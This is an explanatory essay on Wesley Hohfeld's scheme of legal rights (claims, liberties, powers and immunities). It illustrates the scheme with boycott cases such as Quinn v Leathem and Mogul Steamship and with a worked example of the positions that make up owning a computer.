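# What a right is made of: claims, liberties, powers and immunities, from property to robot rights

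## The four things the word "right" can mean

A right is an entitlement to do something, to be in some state, or to have other people do something or refrain from doing it. People speak of rights in law, morality, clubs and games, and they claim them for individuals, companies, nations, animals and, lately, robots. The usual account of what rights consist of comes from the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1879–1918), who argued that lawyers were using the word "right" for four different relations between people: the claim, the privilege, the power and the immunity. Many later writers say "liberty" instead of "privilege", which is easier to follow because Hohfeld did not mean a special favour.

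Four ordinary sentences show the spread. You have a right to pick up a shell you find on the beach. An employee has a right to her wages. A homeowner has a right to sell the house. And American citizens have a right that Congress not order them to kneel every day before a cross. (The shell, the wages and the cross are examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), a long online survey of the subject.)

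These rights differ in what they mean for other people. The one involving the shell requires nothing of anyone. The right to the wages requires the employer to pay. Selling the house changes other people's duties. Before the sale, visitors need the old owner's permission to come in, and afterward they need the new owner's. A statute that ordered the kneeling would fail, because Congress can't create that duty under the Constitution.

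### Claims and liberties

The wages are the simplest case. The employer owes the employee a duty to pay, so if the employer doesn't pay, it wrongs her in particular. Philosophers call a duty owed to someone in particular a directed duty, and use it to define a claim. A has a claim against B that B do something if and only if B owes A a duty to do it. The claim and the duty are the same relation, described from A's side and from B's. The "something" can also be an omission. A child has a claim against abuse, which means everyone owes the child a duty not to abuse them, even though nobody agreed to it.

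Your right to pick up the shell is different, because no one has to hand it to you or help you look for it. You wrong nobody by picking it up, so your right consists in the absence of a duty. A has a liberty against B to do something if and only if A owes B no duty *not* to do it. You have a liberty to take an empty seat in the cinema or to paint your bedroom red. A driving licence gives its holder a liberty that other people lack.

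A liberty concerns only its holder's duties, so it doesn't settle whether others have a duty not to interfere. If you are at liberty to pick up a shell, another walker may still take it first, and you will have no grounds for complaint. Hohfeld thought some eminent judges had missed this point.

### Powers and immunities

When people sell a house, make a promise or invite a guest in, they change their own or one another's claims, duties and liberties. A promise gives a claim to the person who receives it. An invitation removes the guest's duty to stay outside. A ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck gives him a new duty. Writers on rights call a claim, duty or liberty a "position" (or "incident"). A has a power if and only if A is able to change A's own positions or someone else's.

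Hohfeld's test for being "able to change" a legal position was whether the change resulted from facts under a person's voluntary control. Herstein (2023) finds this too broad in *Legal Rights*, a survey of the law side of the subject. Someone who punches a stranger acts voluntarily and acquires a new duty to pay compensation, yet it would be odd to say that the punch exercised a legal power. Some writers therefore add that the person must *intend* the legal change. This still seems too broad, because a homeless man may commit a crime in order to be sent to prison. The philosopher Joseph Raz looked instead at why the law attaches the change to the act. On his view, signing a contract is the exercise of a power because the law gives effect to the signature on the expectation that people sign contracts only in order to bind themselves. The punch fails this test, and so does the homeless man's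 crime, since the law doesn't punish crimes in order to let people arrange their own imprisonment.

A has an immunity against B, in some respect, if and only if B lacks the power to change A's positions in that respect. Citizens' protection against compulsory worship is an immunity, which differs from a claim. If citizens had only a claim that Congress not pass a law requiring them to kneel, Congress could breach its duty and pass the law anyway. They would then have a valid obligation to kneel, though they could complain that Congress had wronged them by imposing it. Because they have an immunity, such a law would not oblige them to kneel.

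### The two tables

Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, was suspicious of formal definitions. He thought the basic legal relations could not be defined in terms of anything else, so he set them out in two tables and then worked through cases. The tables need four more terms for the other party's side of each relation: "duty", "no-claim" (Hohfeld wrote "no-right"), "liability" and "disability".

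The table of correlatives gives the position that the other party must have:

| If X has | then Y has |
|---|---|
| a claim | a duty |
| a liberty | a no-claim |
| a power | a liability |
| an immunity | a disability |

Hohfeld's running example was a landowner, X, and another man, Y. X has a claim that Y stay off the land, so Y has a duty to X to stay off. X has a liberty to walk on the land, so Y has a no-claim, which means that Y has no claim that X stay off. X has the power to let Y in, so Y has a liability, which means that X can end Y's duty to stay off whether or not Y wants him to. Y cannot sell X's land, so Y has a disability, and X has an immunity against such a sale.

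The table of opposites stays with one person. It pairs each position with the one that its holder cannot have at the same time:

| If X has | then X lacks | On X's land |
|---|---|---|
| a claim | a no-claim | X has a claim that Y stay off, so it is false that X has no such claim |
| a liberty | a duty | X is at liberty to enter, so X owes Y no duty to stay off |
| a power | a disability | X is able to sell the land, so X is under no disability to sell it |
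| an immunity | a liability | Y is unable to sell X's land, so X is not liable to lose it in that way |

The eight terms rest on only two ideas, owing a duty and being able to change a position. If we negate both halves of the definition of a claim, we get that Y has *no* claim that X stay off if and only if X owes Y *no* duty to stay off. The second half of that sentence is the definition of X's liberty to enter. So the liberty row of the first table is the claim row negated, with X and Y swapped. The immunity row comes from the power row in the same way.

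Hohfeld warned that the opposites in his table are easy to misread. A liberty excludes only a duty of the *contrary* content, so a liberty to enter land rules out a duty to stay off it, but not a duty to enter. Suppose that X has contracted with Y to go onto X's own land, perhaps to mend a wall that shelters them both. X now has a duty to enter, and he still has his liberty to enter because he has no duty to stay off.

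X has lost the liberty to stay away. In everyday speech, "I'm at liberty to go" usually means that I may go or not go, which takes two of Hohfeld's liberties, one for each option. Some writers call the pair a full liberty and either one alone a half-liberty. A child of school age has a half-liberty to attend school, and a conscript has a half-liberty to enlist. If X had neither half-liberty, X would owe Y both a duty to enter and a duty to stay off, and would have to break one of them. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, observed in the eighteenth century that a consistent body of law cannot both command and forbid the same act.

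### One person at a time

Each position also holds against a particular person, so X can have a duty to one person and a liberty towards another. Hohfeld imagined that X has promised Y by contract not to sell the land to a third man, Z. X then has a duty to Y not to sell to Z, but is still at liberty to do so towards everyone else. He also keeps the *power* to sell, so if he goes ahead, he changes who owns the land and breaks his duty to Y. Herstein cites a more extreme case, an old rule of English markets under which a thief could apparently pass on good title to stolen goods, though he had no liberty to sell them.

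A person can also have a claim without the liberty that usually accompanies it. If X promised Y to stay off his own land for a year, X would have no liberty against Y to enter it, but he would still have a claim that Y stay off.

An owner's right is said to hold against the whole world. In a second article, published in 1917, Hohfeld broke such a right down into a very large number of separate but similar claims, one against each other person. X has one claim against Y and another against the postman, which is why X can give the postman permission to walk up the path without changing Y's duty.

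### What "liability" means here

"Liability" is the most confusing of the eight words, because lawyers and insurers use it to mean a duty to pay. In Hohfeld's sense, it means only being subject to someone else's power, and it can benefit the person who has it. For example, if the owner of a watch abandons it, everyone else gains a liberty to pick it up and a power to become its owner by doing so. Until then, they were all under a liability to gain that liberty and power.

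An offer sent by post works similarly. Suppose A writes to B offering a piece of land for ten thousand dollars. Once the letter arrives, B has the power to bind them both to the deal by posting an acceptance. A has the matching liability until the offer lapses or A withdraws it. Hohfeld reckoned that if the land is worth fifteen thousand dollars, the power is worth about five thousand to B, although neither of them yet has a duty to do anything.

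The distinction had some use in court. A Virginia statute made free white men between twenty-one and sixty "liable to serve as jurors". On Hohfeld's reading, these men did not yet have a duty to serve. They were open to having one imposed on them, and it arose only when the court officers and the parties took the steps to call a particular man. Hohfeld applied the same reasoning to innkeepers. A legal writer of the time had puzzled over how an innkeeper could have a duty to serve every member of the public at once. Hohfeld answered that the innkeeper has no such duty, and that each traveller has a power to *create* a duty by asking for a room and offering to pay.

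Immunities could also be worth a lot of money, as American railway and insurance companies knew when they fought over tax exemptions. In *Phoenix Insurance Co. v. Tennessee* (1895), the Supreme Court compared a grant of "rights, privileges, and immunities" with a later one that left out "immunities". Justice Peckham thought the omission was significant because "immunity" was the more accurate name for freedom from tax.

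An immunity holds only against people who lack the power in question. Y has no power to sell X's land, so X is immune from a sale by Y. But if a court gives a sheriff a writ to sell the land for X's debts, the sheriff has that power and X has a liability towards him. If X appoints an agent to sell the land, he also has a liability towards the agent, which he created himself.

### Orders, active and passive

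Claims and liberties, which philosophers call first-order, are about acts, such as walking on land, paying wages or picking up shells. Powers and immunities, which they call second-order, are about changes to claims and liberties, or to other powers and immunities. For example, an admiral who relieves a captain of duty uses a power to take away the captain's power to command.

A different division, which the philosopher David Lyons drew in 1970, follows the grammar of the sentence. A right *to do* something is active, since it concerns what its holder may or can do. A right *that someone else* do something, or not do it, is passive. The two divisions cross:

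| | Active: a right to do | Passive: a right that others do or not do |
|---|---|---|
| First order: acts | liberty | claim |
| Second order: changes to positions | power | immunity |

This gives a useful test for any assertion of a right. "I have a right to speak" should, on its face, be a liberty or a power, and it can't be a power unless speaking changes somebody's position. "I have a right that you not interrupt" has to be a claim or an immunity. Ordinary speech doesn't always follow this pattern. When an employee says she has a right "to be paid", the phrase sounds active, but she means a claim that her employer pay her. A short phrase can also stand for several positions at once, as "my property" nearly always does.

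Rights can take the same four forms whether they come from law, morality or custom. Hohfeld wrote about law, where statutes, court decisions and private acts such as contracts and wills create rights. Moral rights rest on moral reasons, and customary rights on local convention. A promise between friends, for example, creates a moral claim whether or not any court would enforce it. It still matters which system a speaker has in mind, because a person can have a legal liberty to do what morality forbids, as in Herstein's example of using tax havens.

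### Doubts about the scheme

Not everyone has accepted all eight positions as genuine, and the first dispute was over liberties. In 1920 Albert Kocourek, an American law professor and one of Hohfeld's most persistent critics, asked what legal significance there could be in a man smoking his own cigar in his own study. Since the law imposes nothing on anyone there, he saw no legal relation. Hohfeld had answered an earlier version of this objection in a footnote, where he wrote that a rule that permits "is just as real as a rule of law that forbids". His defenders added a practical point, which seems a good answer. If a neighbour sues over the smoke and loses, the judge has ruled that the smoker owed the neighbour no duty, and this is a ruling of law like any other.

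The more recent dispute is over immunities. Duarte (2024), in *Immunities as Mere Propositions About the Law*, accepts that legal rules confer liberties but denies that they confer immunities. He argues that every legal position must come from a rule, and that every rule is about some action. A rule can enable a person to sell land, but when no rule enables Y to sell X's land, "X has an immunity" just describes the absence of such a rule. Y can't sell the land on either account. Duarte's view is harder to reconcile with constitutional provisions such as the one that stops Congress from ordering worship, which at least look like rules made to withhold a power. Even if he is right, people care whether others can change their legal positions, and the word "immunity" still marks that difference.

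Even the pairing of claims with duties has critics. The Scottish jurist Neil MacCormick pointed to a law that gives the children of someone who has died a right to a share of the estate, against the executor. Until a court appoints an executor, the children seem to have a right although nobody has the matching duty. A defender of Hohfeld can reply that the children have only the prospect of a claim, which becomes a claim when the court uses its power to appoint an executor. But lawyers say the children have a right from the day of the death, so this reply keeps the definition by departing from ordinary legal usage.

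### Bentham, Salmond and Hohfeld

Hohfeld's distinctions had precursors. *The Legal Rights Debate in Analytical Jurisprudence from Bentham to Hohfeld* (Singer, 1983) starts with a work that Bentham wrote in 1782, which separated rights that consist in the absence of a duty from rights that consist in a duty on others. The work did not appear in print until 1945, long after Hohfeld's death. Bentham used "power" differently from Hohfeld, to mean roughly an exceptional permission to do things that affect other people, such as a police officer's permission to make an arrest. He also had no word for the person against whom someone else holds a liberty.

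John Salmond, a jurist who worked in New Zealand, had already described liberties, powers and immunities, with their correlatives, in his *Jurisprudence* of 1902. But he used "liability" for the position of a person facing either a liberty or a power. Hohfeld separated the two by coining "no-right", and he set out in a table the opposites that Salmond had mentioned only in passing. Singer concludes that Hohfeld built his system on Salmond's. Hohfeld himself gave Salmond much less credit. In a footnote, he acknowledges that Salmond's book led him to a judge's opinion on the "right" to fire off a gun, then complains that Salmond had overlooked the importance of privilege. Balganesh, Sichelman and Smith, in *Hohfeld at the Crossroads*, add the German jurist Ernst Bierling to the list of predecessors.

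Hohfeld published his two articles in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1913 and 1917, and died the next year with the project unfinished. He wrote the first mainly for law students. *Wesley Hohfeld's Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (Sichelman 2021), an annotated edition, describes it as one of the most-cited law articles of all time and notes that students and professors have found it hard to read. Hohfeld hoped it would be of practical use. He compared the eight positions to a lowest common denominator, which makes a third and two fifths easier to compare by turning them into five fifteenths and six fifteenths. In the same way, the positions show what an option to buy land has in common with an agent's authority, since both consist largely of a power on one side and a liability on the other.

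The choice among the four matters most to the other party, Y, who can't tell what a demand for "a right" would involve unless it specifies the kind. If X gains a claim, Y has to do something or refrain from doing it. If X gains a liberty, Y doesn't have to do anything, but can't get a court to stop X, even when X's actions hurt Y. If X gains a power, X can change some of Y's positions. If X gains an immunity, Y can't change a particular position of X's.

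## A trade boycott in court: how judges turned a liberty into a claim

In *Quinn v Leathem* (1901), the House of Lords, then the highest court for Britain and Ireland, ruled for a butcher who had sued trade union officers for turning a customer against him. Twelve years later, Hohfeld criticized the argument of one of the judges, Lord Lindley, for starting with a liberty and treating it as a claim partway through.

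### The butcher, his customer and the union

Leathem had a meat business in Lisburn, near Belfast, and some of his men did not belong to the local butchers' union. When the union objected, he asked it to admit them and offered to pay their dues. The union refused. It told Andrew Munce, a Belfast trader who had bought Leathem's beef for twenty years, that it would call Munce's workers out on strike unless he stopped buying. It also called out Dickie, one of Leathem's employees. Leathem lost a good deal of business and sued Quinn, the union's treasurer, along with other officers. A jury awarded him £200, and every appeal court upheld the verdict.

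No written contract bound Munce to go on buying from Leathem. If Munce was at liberty to buy his beef elsewhere, Leathem had no claim that he remain a customer. Leathem therefore needed a claim against the union's officers, and a recent House of Lords decision, *Allen v Flood* (1898), seemed to rule one out. In that case, ironworkers objected to working alongside certain woodworkers. A union official named Allen told the employer that most of the ironworkers would leave unless it dismissed the woodworkers, and the employer dismissed them. The jury found that Allen had acted maliciously, but the Lords held that he had done the woodworkers no legal wrong, because a bad motive doesn't by itself make a lawful act unlawful.

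### Lord Lindley's argument

Lindley got round *Allen v Flood* by starting from Leathem's freedom to trade. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Leathem was at liberty to earn his living in his own way, so long as he broke no law and infringed nobody's rights.
2. This included a liberty to deal with anyone who was willing to deal with him.
3. "This liberty is a right recognised by law."
4. The correlative of this right is a general duty on everyone not to prevent its free exercise, except so far as their own liberty of action justifies them.
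5. Leathem's liberty to deal with customers would be worthless if they were not free to deal with him. So anyone who wrongfully interferes with the customers in order to hurt Leathem wrongs him as well.
6. The union's officers had a duty to leave Leathem, his customers and his workers undisturbed, and they broke it.

In steps 1 and 2, "liberty" means only that Leathem had no duty not to trade. Step 3 renames the liberty a "right", which is harmless so far because people often call liberties rights. But step 4 gives this "right" the correlative of a claim, which is a duty. The correlative of a liberty is a no-claim, which here means that nobody could demand that Leathem stop trading. Hohfeld suspected that the word "right" had misled Lindley, and complained of a "sudden and question-begging shift in the use of terms".

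The inference fails for the same reason it would with the shell on the beach. Leathem's liberty to sell to Munce concerned only his own duties, not what the union owed him. Suppose a second butcher also wanted to sell to Munce, who needed only one supplier. Both butchers would be at liberty to sell to him, and whichever got the order would prevent the other from selling. If each butcher's liberty gave the other a duty not to prevent the sale, neither would be at liberty to sell to Munce.

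Lindley's exception in step 4, for people whose own liberty justifies the interference, was presumably meant for cases like this. But the union's members had liberties too, and Lindley accepted that workmen may combine to refuse work except on their own terms. We can't tell whether that liberty included threatening Munce with a strike without already knowing whether they owed Leathem a duty not to do so, which is the question the argument was supposed to answer.

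A kinder reading is that Lindley meant a *protected* freedom by "liberty" all along. The word then keeps the same meaning throughout, but he needs some other ground for the protection. He relied on *Lumley v Gye* (1853), which held that a theatre manager could be liable for luring away a singer under contract to a rival, and he thought the principle covered any wrongful act intended to damage a particular person. He also argued that the union had coerced Munce, and that many people acting together can coerce where one person could not. Both are reasons for imposing a duty, though people may disagree about their weight, and neither follows from the fact that Leathem was at liberty to trade.

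Hohfeld wrote that whether a liberty like Leathem's should come with a claim against interference was "ultimately a question of justice and policy", and he never said that the union should have won. The other judges in *Quinn* had treated it partly as a question of that kind. Lord Shand, for example, thought the case differed from *Allen v Flood* in the defendants' purpose, since Allen had been promoting his own side's trade interests and Quinn's union had set out to injure Leathem.

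Parliament soon changed the law. Under the Trade Disputes Act 1906, people who acted together in a trade dispute were liable only if the same act would have been a wrong when done by one person alone. In 1941 the House of Lords found for union officials in a case from the Isle of Lewis, where dockers had refused to handle goods for some independent tweed producers. The judges accepted that the officials were mainly trying to advance their members' interests. Since 1980, Parliament has restricted industrial action against employers outside the original dispute. Traders were at liberty to trade throughout these changes in the law on boycotts.

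### Three ways to have a shrimp salad

Hohfeld found the same mixture of liberty and claim in a book by John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor. Gray wrote that he had a right to eat shrimp salad he had paid for, even though he knew it always gave him colic. Hohfeld reused this example but changed the surrounding facts.

In Gray's original version, the single word "right" covers both a liberty and a claim. The diner is at liberty to eat the salad, so other people have no claim that he leave it alone. He also has a claim against each of them that they let him eat it, so each of them has a duty not to interfere.

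In the second version, the salad belongs to four other people, A, B, C and D. They tell X that he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise to stay out of his way. X is now at liberty to eat the salad, so he wrongs none of them if he does. But if A grips the dish so tightly that X can't get at the food, A doesn't wrong X either, because X has no claim that A let go. The owners' permission ended X's duty to leave the salad alone but placed no new duty on them.

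In the third version, X owns the salad and promises Y by contract that he will never eat it. X owes Y a duty not to eat it, and Y has the matching claim. X has made no such promise to A, B, C and D, so as far as they are concerned he may eat it. X still has a claim that Y not eat it, so neither X nor Y is at liberty toward the other to eat the salad.

| Version | Is X at liberty to eat the salad? | What claims does X have? |
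|---|---|---|
| X has bought the salad | Yes, against everyone | That others not interfere with his eating it |
| The owners license X to eat it | Yes | None that the owners let him have it |
| X owns the salad but has promised Y not to eat it | Not against Y, but yes against A, B, C and D | That Y not eat it, among others |

The second version is the one that bears on *Quinn v Leathem*. It gives X a liberty but leaves others free to get in his way, so a person can have a liberty without others having a duty not to interfere. In the third version, X has a claim without the liberty that usually goes with it, like the owner who promised to stay off his own land. A judge who has established only the liberty or only the claim therefore still has to argue for the other.

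Gray's book had a similar example, in which a town ordinance lets the constable kill any dog without a collar. Gray said the constable may have a legal right to kill such dogs. Hohfeld replied that the ordinance had only removed the constable's duty to the dog's owner not to kill it. It would take something more to give everyone else a duty not to interfere.

### Two rights in collision

*Mogul Steamship Co v McGregor*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1889 and the House of Lords in 1892, was also about a boycott, but this time by businesses. Shipping firms had combined to keep the China tea trade for themselves, and offered merchants a rebate for using only their ships. The Mogul company, which they had shut out, sued them for conspiracy. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bowen saw "an apparent conflict or antinomy between two rights": the plaintiffs' right to protection in their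 trade, and the defendants' right to run their business as they thought best.

Bowen rightly called the conflict only apparent, but using "right" for both sides made it hard to see why. Hohfeld read the plaintiffs' right as a claim and the defendants' right as a liberty. If the Mogul company had a claim that the other firms not offer the rebates, those firms had a duty not to offer them and so were not at liberty to. The two rights could not both exist, so the court had to decide which one did instead of weighing them against each other.

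Two liberties, on the other hand, can easily interfere with each other. The Mogul company and its rivals were all at liberty to carry tea, but the law did not guarantee that they would all get cargoes. Both courts ruled for the defendants, so the company had no claim against this sort of competition. Today such a cartel would probably break the Competition Act 1998, so a business that tried the same thing might not have the liberty that the Mogul company's rivals had.

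Hohfeld thought Justice Cave, one of the judges the Lords had asked for advice, had drawn the line better in *Allen v Flood*. Cave noted that lawyers in the case kept saying that a man has a perfect right to fire off a gun, when they seemed to mean only that he is at liberty to fire it as long as he violates nobody's rights. Cave distinguished this liberty from a right in the strict sense, which a court can protect by stopping or remedying a violation.

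Although Cave drew the distinction, he would still have held Allen liable, as Oliphant (2007) points out in *Lost quote*, a message to a discussion list for tort scholars. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as assault or trespass, for which a court can award damages.) Cave thought there was a right, in his strict sense, to carry on a trade without disturbance, and that Allen had violated the woodworkers' right to dispose of their labour without molestation. Oliphant was replying to Robert Stevens, who had said that *Quinn* was hard to reconcile with Cave's opinion and was in any case wrong. On the existence of a right to trade, at least, Cave was much closer to Lindley than Hohfeld's praise suggests.

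Another judge in *Allen v Flood*, Justice Hawkins, held that Allen had invaded the plaintiffs' legal right "freely to pursue their lawful calling". Hohfeld listed this among many examples of the same confusion. A person who may pursue a calling is at liberty to do so, but that liberty does not by itself establish that Allen had a duty not to interfere.

Hohfeld blamed such mistakes on the assumption that lawyers could analyse every legal relation into rights and duties. He first made this complaint about trusts, where one person holds property for another's benefit, but meant it to apply generally. He thought legal writers were trying "to treat as simple that which is really complex", and he called the effort commendable but also a serious obstacle to solving legal problems correctly. Someone who has only the terms "rights" and "duties" will probably call a liberty a right and then look for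 a duty to go with it. Hohfeld wanted lawyers to separate the parts of a legal relation before they tried to simplify it.

### Harm that the law allows

The older writers expected each liberty to come with a duty on others not to interfere. Singer traces this expectation to a theory he finds in Bentham, in the jurist John Austin and most clearly in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). On this theory, the law should leave people free to do whatever doesn't harm others. If liberties cover only harmless acts, nobody has a good reason to interfere with them, so it seems natural to give everyone a duty not to. Austin wrote that he would have only a "sorry liberty" if the law did not also restrain his fellow subjects.

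But the law let people harm one another in many ways. In 1879 Edward Weeks published a treatise on what lawyers call *damnum absque injuria*, or damage without a legal wrong. In one of his cases, a churchgoer sued another member of the congregation for singing, reading and talking so loudly that he couldn't listen to the sermon. The court dismissed the case, partly because it feared how many other people might sue if he won. Weeks also described an upstream mill owner who could reasonably dam a river even though this deprived the owners downstream of some of its benefits. In 1894 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a man may open a shop in a village that can support only one, even if he expects and intends to ruin the deserving widow who already keeps one there.

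On Lindley's reasoning, the widow seems to have a case, because she is at liberty to sell groceries and the newcomer is preventing her from doing it. To explain why she loses, we have to say that he is at liberty to compete with her and that she has no claim that he refrain. Mill had treated losses from competition as an exception to his general rule. Singer argues that later writers came to see how large the exception was. A theory that permitted only harmless acts poorly described an economy in which people made their living by taking one another's customers.

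The mistake could matter a great deal in labour disputes. In *Hitchman Coal & Coke Co. v. Mitchell* (1917), a mining company asked the American courts to stop a union from organising its miners. The company was at liberty to hire only non-union men. According to Walter Wheeler Cook, a law professor who defended Hohfeld's scheme, the Supreme Court inferred from this liberty that the union had a duty not to try to recruit the company's miners. Cook objected that the union might have its own liberty to organise them. He agreed that some ways of interfering with the company's arrangements were unlawful, but said this didn't make all of them unlawful.

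Singer goes further and says that Hohfeld defined legal liberty as freedom to harm others. This seems too strong. Hohfeld's definition covers Kocourek's cigar smoker just as well as a trader ruining a competitor, so it allows for harm without requiring it. Frydrych (2019), in *Hohfeld vs. the Legal Realists*, denies that Hohfeld was a Legal Realist or that his analysis has to serve the Realists' politics. The Realists were American scholars, mostly of the generation after Hohfeld, who argued that judges' decisions depended a good deal on considerations outside the law. The examples here support Frydrych, because the step from a liberty to a duty on others fails for a union as well as for an employer. A union's liberty to organise does not imply that the company has a duty to let it try.

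### Is a bare liberty a right at all?

Some philosophers would say that the guest who may eat the salad if he can get it has no *right* to eat it, because he has only a bare liberty, which puts no duty on anyone else. J. L. Mackie held that a right, in the most important sense, combines a liberty with a claim, so its holder may do the thing and others must not stop him. Joseph Raz reached a similar result from his view that a right must be a ground for holding someone else to a duty.

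If a liberty is a right only when others have a duty not to interfere, Lindley's argument still fails, and is if anything harder to defend. He needed to establish the duty before he could call Leathem's liberty a right, but he started by calling it a right and inferred the duty from that.

There is still some reason to keep the ordinary usage, which counts a liberty as a right. We say that a witness has a right not to incriminate himself, which Hohfeld analysed as simply the absence of a witness's normal duty to testify. The liberty matters a great deal to the witness, who could otherwise be punished for refusing to answer. Hohfeld also noted that a statute taking away a person's liberties could raise questions under the American Constitution, whether or not anyone else had a duty to respect them.

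H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, replied that bare liberties seem odd because we seldom meet one without some protection around it. You are at liberty to scratch your head, and nobody has a specific duty to let you. But other people have a duty not to assault you, and it is hard to stop someone from scratching their head without grabbing their arm. Hart called these surrounding duties a "protective perimeter". The guest at the salad has one too, because the owners may hold on to the dish but may not hit him to stop him eating.

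How far this perimeter helps depends on the kind of interference. Leathem had claims against assault and against damage to his property, so the union could not lawfully have beaten him or wrecked his shop. It did neither, and instead put pressure on his customer. The perimeter works well for a liberty like scratching one's head, but it leaves out much of the protection needed by someone whose liberty depends on other people's cooperation.

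The courts have partly filled the gap by looking at the wrong done to the customer. In a case from 1620, a man drove away a quarry's customers by threatening them with violence and lawsuits. In another, from 1794, a ship's crew fired a cannon at a canoe on its way to trade with a rival ship. The people in the canoe had a claim not to be shot at. The courts allowed the rival trader to sue as well, and so used the wrong done to the customers to protect the trader's liberty to trade.

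English law now keeps this protection within narrow limits, as Hamblen (2021) explains in the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Secretary of State for Health and another v Servier Laboratories Ltd*. Lindley's passage about the customers' freedom to deal (step 5 above) is still the rationale for a tort called causing loss by unlawful means. But the defendant must intend to cause the claimant loss, and must do something unlawful *against the third party* that affects the third party's freedom to deal with the claimant. An earlier judge had worried about a pizza company whose drivers win business by speeding and jumping red lights. Its competitors lose trade because of these illegal acts, but they have no claim under the tort.

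The dispute before the Supreme Court shows how much harm the tort's limits exclude. Health authorities in England alleged that the drug company Servier had deceived the European Patent Office and the English courts to get and keep a patent on a blood pressure medicine, which delayed cheaper versions and cost the authorities more than £200 million. The court assumed for the sake of argument that all this was true, but the claim under this tort still failed because the authorities had no dealings with the patent office or the courts for Servier to interfere with. The authorities had been at liberty to buy a cheaper medicine if anyone offered one, but this tort gave them no claim against a company that used deceit to prevent the offer.

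There is also a reason to doubt that the perimeter turns a liberty into a right by Mackie's or Raz's standards. The claim against assault protects people whatever they are doing, including things they are not at liberty to do. If X breaks his promise and starts eating the salad, Y can sue him but still can't punch him. On Raz's view, the duty not to punch X would rest on X's interest in not being hurt, and it would exist whether or not X was allowed to eat. Hart's reply explains well why most liberties are worth having, but some liberties get much more protection than others. The widow with the village shop, for example, can stop the newcomer from smashing her windows but not from selling cheaper bread.

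## Owning a computer: how one right is built from many

The widow with the village shop was at liberty to sell bread, but she had hardly any protection against competitors. If she owned the building, her position there was much stronger. She could use it, keep people out, let them in or sell it, and nobody else could sell it for her. Ownership takes all four kinds of position, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how they fit together with the example of a computer:

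| Order | Position | What it means for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| First | Liberty | She has no duty not to use the computer |
| First | Claim | Everyone else has a duty to her not to use it |
| Second | Power to waive the claim | She can let a friend use it |
| Second | Power to annul the claim | She can abandon the computer |
| Second | Power to transfer the claim | She can make someone else the owner |
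| Second | Immunity | Nobody else can waive, annul or transfer her claim |

Each part gives the owner something the others don't. If she had only the liberty, a flatmate could keep the computer out of her reach, much as the owners of the shrimp salad could hold on to the dish. If she also had the claim but no immunity, the flatmate could end a stranger's duty to leave the computer alone by telling him to help himself. Without the powers, she couldn't lend the computer, sell it or get rid of it.

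The owner has a pair of liberties, because she may use the computer or leave it switched off. She normally also has the power to sell it and is free to sell or not. Not every power comes with such a choice. As Wenar points out in *The Nature of Rights* (2005), a judge who has to impose a fixed sentence has the power to send a convict to prison but no discretion about using it.

All these positions have limits. Owning a computer doesn't give you a liberty to hit someone with it or to break into other people's machines, and the state may be able to take it as evidence in a criminal case despite your immunity. People can also hold some of these positions without the others. An employee with a work laptop may use it but can't sell it. A trustee can sell the trust's property and keep strangers away from it, but has a duty not to use it for his own benefit.

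Wenar draws almost the same diagram for a person's right over her own body. She may move it or keep still, other people have a duty not to touch it, she can waive that duty, and nobody else can waive it for her. But this diagram leaves out the power to transfer, which is special to owning a thing. You can let a surgeon operate on your body, but you can't make it the surgeon's.

### The core and the extras

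An owner's powers need protection too. A government could leave people's claims over their property alone but take away their power to sell it. An immunity against this would be third-order, because it would protect a power to change claims. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the US government cannot simply abolish a landowner's right to sell a plot, because the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment protects it. The government may still take property for public use if it pays.

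In 1961 the jurist Tony Honoré counted eleven standard "incidents" of ownership, among them the rights to possess, use and manage a thing and to receive income from it. Two of these incidents are burdens, so the right of ownership also includes a duty to prevent harm and a liability to lose the thing to creditors.

The philosopher Carl Wellman distinguished a right's "defining core" from its "associated elements", which some holders of the right may have and others may lack. The encyclopedia puts a claim at the core of property rights. If that is right, the third-order immunity is an associated element, and a woman would still own her computer even if her government could abolish sales.

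Saying how to find the core is harder. *Rights Modelling* (2017) describes Wellman's method, which is to interpret the language of the law that creates the right and then imagine its holder in a dispute with someone else. The core is whatever advantage the law would give her in that dispute, provided that the advantage could give her what he calls "dominion" (an idea his critics have found underdeveloped). But a computer's owner can get into different disputes. She relies on her claim if a thief has taken the computer, but on her power if she has sold it and a relative says the sale is void. The method seems to give a different core in each case, unless we already know which dispute is typical.

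### Counting a right against the world

In the table, "everyone else" has a duty not to use the computer. Hohfeld thought that every legal relation holds between exactly two people, so he had to split this into separate duties, one for each other person. Lawyers call a right that binds people in general a right *in rem* (Latin for "against a thing"), and a right against one person or a few a right *in personam*. Hohfeld disliked the Latin because nobody can have a right against a thing such as a computer, which can't owe its owner anything. He replaced the terms with "multital" and "paucital". Each of the many similar claims that an owner holds is a multital right.

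Suppose that there are only five people in the world, A, B, C, D and E, and that A owns the computer. On Hohfeld's account, she has four claims:

- a claim against B that B not use it;
- a claim against C that C not use it;
- a claim against D that D not use it;
- a claim against E that E not use it.

Each of the four has a matching duty to A. The next table shows who has a duty not to use the computer, and to whom, if A lends it to B or sells it to him:

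| | At the start | After A lends it to B | After A sells it to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | owner | owner | duty to B |
| B | duty to A | no duty to A | owner |
| C | duty to A | duty to A | duty to B |
| D | duty to A | duty to A | duty to B |
| E | duty to A | duty to A | duty to B |

When A lends B the computer, she waives her claim against him, which gives him a liberty to use it, and keeps her other three claims. A loan usually also creates new relations, such as B's duty to return the computer.

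The sale changes all four. A's claims end, and B acquires claims against A, C, D and E. As Sreenivasan (2024) explains in *Rights in Rem and the Multital Ménagerie*, Hohfeld avoided saying that A's claims pass to B. He held that a relation with a different person at one end is a different relation, so he described a sale as extinguishing the seller's whole collection of relations and creating a new, similar collection for the buyer.

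Hohfeld thought that B, C, D and E could not share a single duty, because B can break his duty without C breaking hers. The duties also have different contents. If there were only one, C would have a duty that *B* not use the computer, and she has no such duty. Hohfeld also rejected the possibility that A has one claim correlating with four separate duties, but Sreenivasan notes that Hohfeld's arguments only work against the shared duty. Whether A has one claim or four makes no difference to what anyone has to do.

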